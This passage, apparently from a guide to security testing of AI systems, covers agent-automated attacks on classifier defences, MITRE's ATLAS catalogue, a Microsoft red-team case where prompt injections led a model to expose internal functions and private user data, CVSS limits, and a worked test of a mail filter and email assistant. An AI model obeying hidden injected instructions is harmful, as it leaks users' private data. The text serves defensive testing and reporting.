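Adaptive attacks take expert work, which is one reason standard tools often leave them out. AI agents might eventually do this work cheaply. The benchmark AutoAdvExBench tests whether they can break published defences for image classifiers. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within a fixed limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

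The benchmark contains 24 defences from a self-study course, written to be easy to read, and 51 implementations that researchers wrote for their own experiments. In results Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87 percent of the course exercises but only 37 percent of the research implementations. Scores on the exercises also didn't show which model was better at the real task of breaking research code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 percent of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent, but on the research implementations Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 percent and Opus 4 broke 30 percent.

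Part of this gap comes from untidy code rather than good defences. In an earlier round of tests, Carlini and colleagues found that agents couldn't break any of the 16 defences that used an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A defence that survives an agent's attack may therefore just have been hard to run. A successful attack is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the best version of the defence would also fail, because some implementations were simplified or had poor settings.

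In the earlier tests, attacking one defence with these agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The agents were much weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so 37 percent probably understates what agents can do now. *Claudini*, a more recent paper on language models, reports that attacks devised by AI agents succeeded up to 80 percent of the time on one safety model, compared with less than 50 percent for existing methods.

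### The catalogues of attacks

MITRE maintains two catalogues that help testers describe what they did. ATT&CK covers attacks on computers and networks, such as stealing passwords and copying data. ATLAS covers attacks on AI, such as evasion and prompt injection. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are stages or aims such as reconnaissance, and techniques for achieving them. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ATLAS version 5.3.0 has 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 32 mitigations.

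A single attack can need entries from both ATLAS and ATT&CK. In one operation at Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues learned the names of a product's internal functions by writing prompt injections in a language the model had seen little of. They then used a hidden instruction to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The injections belong in ATLAS, but ATT&CK has long covered data theft, so a team that used only one catalogue would have a gap in its record.

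For harms such as hate speech and content about self-harm, Microsoft's testers use categories from the company's standard for responsible AI. These harms can occur without an attacker, so a catalogue of attacks would not give a complete list of them.

The catalogues record what an attacker does, but not how often each technique works or how many attempts it takes. A supplier that advertises that its testing "covers prompt injection in ATLAS" may have sent one prompt or a million. The label makes it easier to find untested techniques, but the buyer still has to ask what knowledge and budget the tests assumed the attacker had.

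### Severity scores for bugs and for models

Security engineers identify a flaw by its CVE number and often rate its severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, needs an account or needs help from a victim, and on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The CVE system handles some flaws well, including one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). According to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, one part of the library loads model files without a setting that would block unsafe content. An attacker who gets a tester to load a malicious file could typically run code on the tester's computer. The flaw has a CVE entry with a critical score of 9.8 and affects versions up to 1.20.1, still the latest in June 2026. The same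 malicious file should work every time on a vulnerable copy, and adding the missing setting would stop it. An engineer can tell whether a company is at risk by checking which version it uses.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the company's email assistant send out the payroll file once in every 200 attempts. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as either low or high. If the attacker needs no account and no help from the victim, and the only damage is a serious loss of confidentiality, the score is 7.5 with low complexity and 5.9 with high complexity. An engineer could defend either rating. Anyone can send an email, which suggests low complexity, but most attempts fail for reasons the attacker can't control, which suggests high. The score doesn't account for the one-in-200 success rate, which matters a great deal to an attacker who can send 1,000 emails.

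Repair is also harder to record. After an engineer fixes a bug like the one in ART, a single test with the malicious file can show whether the fix worked. But suppose the supplier updates the assistant, and leaks fall from 5 in 1,000 attempts to 2 in 1,000. The flaw is still there, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. A different wording of the instruction might also cause leaks as often as before. The CVE entry would have to stay open indefinitely, or somebody would have to decide what failure rate counts as fixed.

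CVSS can still be useful for an AI product when the flaw lies in how engineers connected its parts. Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a flaw, though Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database scored it differently.

The proposed CFE numbers and the FLARE-AI form would cover a wider range of flaws. garak labels its probes with categories from several schemes, including OWASP's list of risks for language models and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), and reports the failure rate separately. This comes closer to describing a statistical weakness, because it gives both the kind of failure and how often it occurred, although the rate applies only to the prompts and model version tested.

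### The mail system under five tests

Suppose the company with the spam filter and the email assistant tests its mail system. An engineer begins with Metasploit and tries every exploit it has for the mail server. The server is up to date, and none of the exploits works.

The engineer then uses ART on the filter, which adds up a score for each word in a message and blocks anything above 5. ART works with numbers, so the engineer converts each message into word counts. To keep the advertisement readable, the engineer lets the attack add words but not remove any. One advertisement scores 7.4. With access to the filter's parameters, the attack finds that the names of the company's products lower the score most, by 0.3 each. Adding five of them lowers the score to 5.9, which is still blocked, but adding ten lowers it to 4.4 and the message gets through.

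The engineer repeats the attack on 1,000 spam messages that the filter normally blocks. With up to ten added words, 620 get through, so the filter's robust accuracy on this set is 38 percent. Next, the engineer simulates an outsider who doesn't know the word scores and adds ten common business words to each message. Each word lowers the score by only about 0.1, so the advertisement ends up at 6.4. In this test, 40 of the 1,000 messages get through.

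The engineer uses garak to send the assistant 200 prompts with hidden instructions and collects five responses to each. All 1,000 responses are acceptable. Finally, the engineer sets up PyRIT with an attacker model that writes an email, reads the assistant's summary of it and writes a better email. On the 212th attempt, the summary includes an employee's salary.

| Test | Simulated attacker | Result |
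|---|---|---|
| Metasploit on the mail server | An outsider with existing exploits | No exploit worked |
| ART on the filter, white-box | Someone with a copy of the filter who can add ten words | 62% of spam delivered |
| ART on the filter, without its parameters | An outsider who guesses ten words | 4% of spam delivered |
| garak on the assistant | An outsider with a fixed list of hidden instructions | All 1,000 responses acceptable |
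| PyRIT on the assistant | Someone who sees each summary and can keep trying | A salary disclosed on attempt 212 |

None of these results contradicts another. Metasploit did not examine the filter's decisions, so the mail server can be free of known flaws while its filter makes mistakes. The two ART tests used the same filter, messages and number of added words, but the attacker knew different things in each. garak and PyRIT tested the same assistant with different budgets, and only PyRIT's attacker could learn from each answer.

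An ordinary spammer doesn't have a copy of the filter, so the 62 percent figure applies mainly to a former employee, a thief, or a spammer who has built a close imitation. The attacker in the PyRIT test saw the assistant's summaries, which a stranger sending email normally can't see. The company should still fix the leak, but it doesn't yet know whether an outsider could find or exploit it.

All five tests left out two important attacks. None of them used an email that had to get past the filter and then manipulate the assistant, although a real attacker would need to do both. PyRIT could test this if the engineer sent its emails through the company's normal mail system. None of them included false spam reports either. The engineer could simulate those with ART, but would need the filter's training data and would have to retrain the filter with the false reports included.

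### What a test report has to say

A reader can tell what kind of attacker a test assumed only if the report gives all five parts of the threat model: what counted as success; what the attacker knew; what the attacker could change; how many attempts, how much computing power and how many hours of expert work were available; and whether the attacker had studied the defence before choosing an attack and whether the defenders could respond during the test.

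The report should describe the target just as precisely, because "the assistant" could mean the supplier's bare model or the company's version with its filters, documents and permission to send email. It should give the versions of the target and the tool, and any settings the tester changed, since even a default such as garak's number of responses can change the result. It should also say who or what judged the answers and how often that judge made mistakes. Counts are more useful than a percentage alone, because "1 of 20" and "50 of 1,000" are both 5 percent but the second is much better evidence.

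A short but adequate report on the filter might read: "An attacker with a copy of Monday's filter added up to ten words to each of 1,000 spam messages that the filter normally blocks, and 620 got through. We used ART 1.20.1 and a standard white-box attack, with no limit on attempts. We did not test false spam reports, and the figures apply only until the filter is retrained on Saturday."
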